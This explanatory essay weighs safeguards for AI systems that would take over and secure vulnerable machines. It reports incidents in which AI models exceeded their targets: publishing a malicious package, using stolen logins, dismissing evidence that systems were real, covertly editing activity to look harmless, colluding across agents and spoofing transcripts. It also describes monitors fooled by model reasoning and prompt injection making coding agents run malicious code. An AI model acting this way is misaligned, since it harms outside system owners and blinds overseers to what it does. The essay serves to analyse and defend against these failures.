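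| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into machines with addresses near its target's, and stopped when it recognised a real company | A sealed copy of the internet |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It needed an email address to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To get the address, it tried to obtain a phone number, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real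 systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the package. When given stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Telling it explicitly that the systems were real did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. In another test, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

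Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models tried to hide what they did, worked with other agents or had goals beyond the exercise. It is less clear that Mythos 5 believed its own explanation. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of doubts it had not expressed. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company now says it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

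In a separate AISI test in July, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. Anthropic also replayed this incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, rising to 5% when it had explicit proof that the developers were real.

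These models were under orders to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how they would behave in an office. They are more relevant to a defensive takeover, in which the AI would also be under orders to break in and would constantly have to judge which machines it may enter. Newer models did better in a simulation designed to provoke this behaviour. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was fake, so nobody knows how they would act in a real one.

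The best safeguard is to have a separate program, rather than the model, control where the model may go by blocking every address that isn't on an approved list. The model should also be able to stop. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. Monitoring helps if the monitor judges the model's actions and not its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about half when it wasn't shown that reasoning.

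It is easy to list machines whose owners have signed up. Listing strangers' routers is much harder because internet providers often give a household a new address, so the address of a vulnerable router one day may belong to a clinic the next.

### Taking orders from an attacker

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. A protective AI would be unusually exposed to this, since much of its work is reading what attackers have left behind. A hostile AI that controlled the hypothetical home router could write in the router's log that the manufacturer had already repaired it, or that the next step was to run a certain program.

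In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gave coding agents a common defensive job: checking an untrusted open-source project for security problems. Instructions hidden in the project made the agents run malicious code on the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* says the attack worked on Claude Code with three Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, in which the project contained no obviously malicious code.

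Khlaaf and Milanov argue that better models won't solve prompt injection, because a language model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. They advise against using AI agents in cyber defence at all. Models are getting harder to fool, though. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by an outside company, Gray Swan. Even a low failure rate is not enough for a system that visits many hostile machines. If one injection in a thousand worked, an attacker who had planted them on 100,000 captured routers could expect to turn the AI against its operator about a hundred times.

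A more promising approach separates reading from acting. One agent inspects the router's files inside a sealed, disposable machine that holds no passwords. It may report only the router's model, its software version and one of a fixed set of findings. A second program, which never receives the attacker's text, uses this report to choose a repair that people have already approved. A successful injection could then make the protector skip a router or choose the wrong repair, but could not make it run the attacker's code on the operator's systems.

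Limiting an AI to approved repairs largely answers the objection, since the agents in AI Now's experiment could run commands on the machine they were supposed to protect. But it also removes AI's main advantage over the white worms of the past, which is the ability to improvise a repair for an unfamiliar device.

Asking a person to approve each step is a weaker safeguard. Khlaaf and Milanov warn that people stop reading requests when they see too many, and an AI securing a million machines would send a lot of them.

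### One mistake on every machine

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. The update contained instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. These referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' Windows machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the memory that held the others. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a bug that let the update through, and the company's earlier tests had never used the 21st piece.

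CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download a fix. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. It took about ten days to get 99% of the machines running Falcon back online. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights.

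All this happened without an attacker, on machines whose owners had paid for the protection. A defensive takeover could cause the same kind of outage, and the owners would not know whom to call.

When many computers have the same protection, such failures can hit all of them at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance per year that its security software will shut down its computers for a day. If they all use different products, about ten hospitals fail each year, on different days, and can send patients to their neighbours. If they all use the same product and it fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 hospitals fail on the same day about once a century. Both cases average ten failures a year, but in the second the neighbouring hospitals are down too and can't take the patients.

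An AI that adapts its repairs to each machine would avoid some of these failures, since a bad repair for one router model wouldn't affect other models. But all copies of the same AI share blind spots. In 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook an essential Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world stopped working properly. A protective AI could make a similar error in every hospital it guarded, for example about the old but certified software in scanners.

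Operators can limit the damage by releasing changes in stages. CrowdStrike did this for new versions of Falcon but not for updates like the one in July 2024. It now stages those too. The July update crashed machines almost immediately, so an hour's trial on a thousand of them would have revealed the problem. Devices can also keep a copy of the old software and return to it if the new version fails to start, though the cheapest routers may not have room for both. Neither measure catches a fault that appears later, for example when a hospital runs its bills at the end of the month.

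### Whoever holds the keys

In 2019, Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, an American software company. The next year they hid a back door in a regular update of its network management program, and about 18,000 customers installed the update. It had a valid signature, the cryptographic mark that shows who issued software, because the intruders had added their code before the company signed it. They used the back door to break further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, and remained undiscovered for months.

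The keys to a protective AI's access channel would be valuable to a thief. If the AI controlled 100 million routers that could each send one megabit per second, a thief with the keys could direct 100 terabits per second at a target, more than 80 times the attack on Dyn in 2016. The thief could also spy on the households behind the routers or disable the routers permanently. Even security-conscious organisations lose keys. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to a commercial AI service in March. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

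The lawful operator could also misuse the system. A government could order it to read an opposition party's mail or disconnect a newspaper while it continued to protect everyone else. An AI that obeyed its overseers would make this easier. Requiring human approval of each action wouldn't help, because, as Happe and colleagues point out, that protects against the mistakes of well-meaning operators but not against malicious ones, who can approve the abuse themselves.

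Dependence on an AI also gives power to whoever can cut off access to it. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access to it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but that access returned only for a limited group of approved American organisations. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model would have lost its protection because another country's government restricted access.

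Rival states are unlikely to let each other's AIs secure their computers. In 2024 the United States banned the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, arguing that Moscow could exploit the company's access to American computers. Kaspersky denied that this was a danger. It then replaced its software on many American machines with a different company's product, and some customers noticed only afterwards. Since the United States banned Russian software that Americans had chosen and paid for, Russia and China would hardly accept an American AI that came uninvited. Inspecting its code would not reassure them for long, because its operator could send it new instructions the next day.

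Countries could instead share patches and run their own protectors. A patch is much easier to accept than a foreign AI, because the receiving country can examine it before installing it and doesn't have to give anybody access. The protectors would still depend on a few companies. Happe and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where American companies accounted for over 52% in May 2026 and Chinese companies for more than 35%. A country that trusted neither could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be some months behind.

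To make theft harder, an operator can divide the power to approve a repair among, for example, five organisations and require three of them to sign. A thief or a government would then have to compromise or coerce three organisations. The protector can also leave after each repair, so that there is no permanent channel to steal, but it would lose the advantage a resident guard has in a case like PHP2Shell.

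### What the safeguards cost in speed

A protective AI with all of these safeguards might work as follows. The times are rough guesses for an operator that has prepared well.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Consent by default | The protector enters only machines whose owners have signed up | None for those machines. Other owners may never answer |
| Narrow permissions | It can install approved patches or block a service, and nothing else | Under a second, but people have to handle unusual cases |
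| Staged, reversible changes | Each repair goes to 1,000 machines for an hour, to 1% of them for four hours, then to the rest | Five hours |
| Signatures and logs | Three of five organisations sign each repair, and a separate program records every action | Minutes to hours per repair |
| Independent protectors | A second company's AI has to agree to each repair | Minutes, and some good repairs fail |
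| Outside audit | Outsiders test each new model before it gets access | Weeks per model |

The delay from staging does the most harm during an attack. In five hours, a worm that doubles every hour grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 30 hours, roughly the pace of the Toronto worm, grows by only 12%. Five hours would also have been too slow for the WordPress flaw in July, which attackers were using 90 minutes after the patch came out. In such cases, the operator could test a block on the vulnerable feature for perhaps ten minutes, then apply it widely before installing the patch.

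The value of a second protector depends on how independent it is of the first. If each AI wrongly approves one harmful repair in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both approve only one in 10,000. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of good repairs, together they block 19% of good repairs, which people then have to review. Two copies of the same model would offer much less protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes and may cooperate. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents followed them.

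Operators could instead give each protector a third of the machines. This causes no delay, and a failure or theft affects only one protector's share. But no second AI would check each repair, so this arrangement suits operators who worry more about one big disaster than about many small errors.

Logs are useful only if the AI can't change them. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined were spoofed, meaning they did not show what had really happened. The program that records a protector's actions should therefore run on a different machine, where the protector can add entries but not delete them. This has almost no effect on speed.

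Someone also has to read the AI's logs, ideally someone other than its operator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Anthropic has since given METR broad access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. It has also let a few outside researchers work inside the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes this but objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The arrangement is also voluntary, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a case in which the company went without an outside check.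 The law would have to require outside checks for an AI with access to millions of machines.

The best closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months. An eight-week audit of each new model would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. That is a long delay, but the operator could keep using the previous, audited model in the meantime.

The weaker version of the proposal remains fairly sound despite these problems. Owners who accept automatic updates have already consented, and five hours is short compared with the two days in which hosting companies installed the PHP fix, let alone the weeks that most organisations need. AI would still find flaws, write patches and test them at full speed, with delays only between finishing a patch and installing it.

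Little of the stronger version remains, because requiring consent by default rules out most defensive takeovers. The exception is an emergency power, supervised by a court, to act on machines that are already attacking others. The operator should not be able to suspend the other safeguards in an emergency, because an attacker could fake one, a government could declare one for its own purposes, and an AI under pressure to finish its task might convince itself that one exists, much as Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The emergency rules should therefore allow less than the ordinary ones. For instance, the protector might be permitted to block a service for 24 hours, but not to install anything or stay on the machine.
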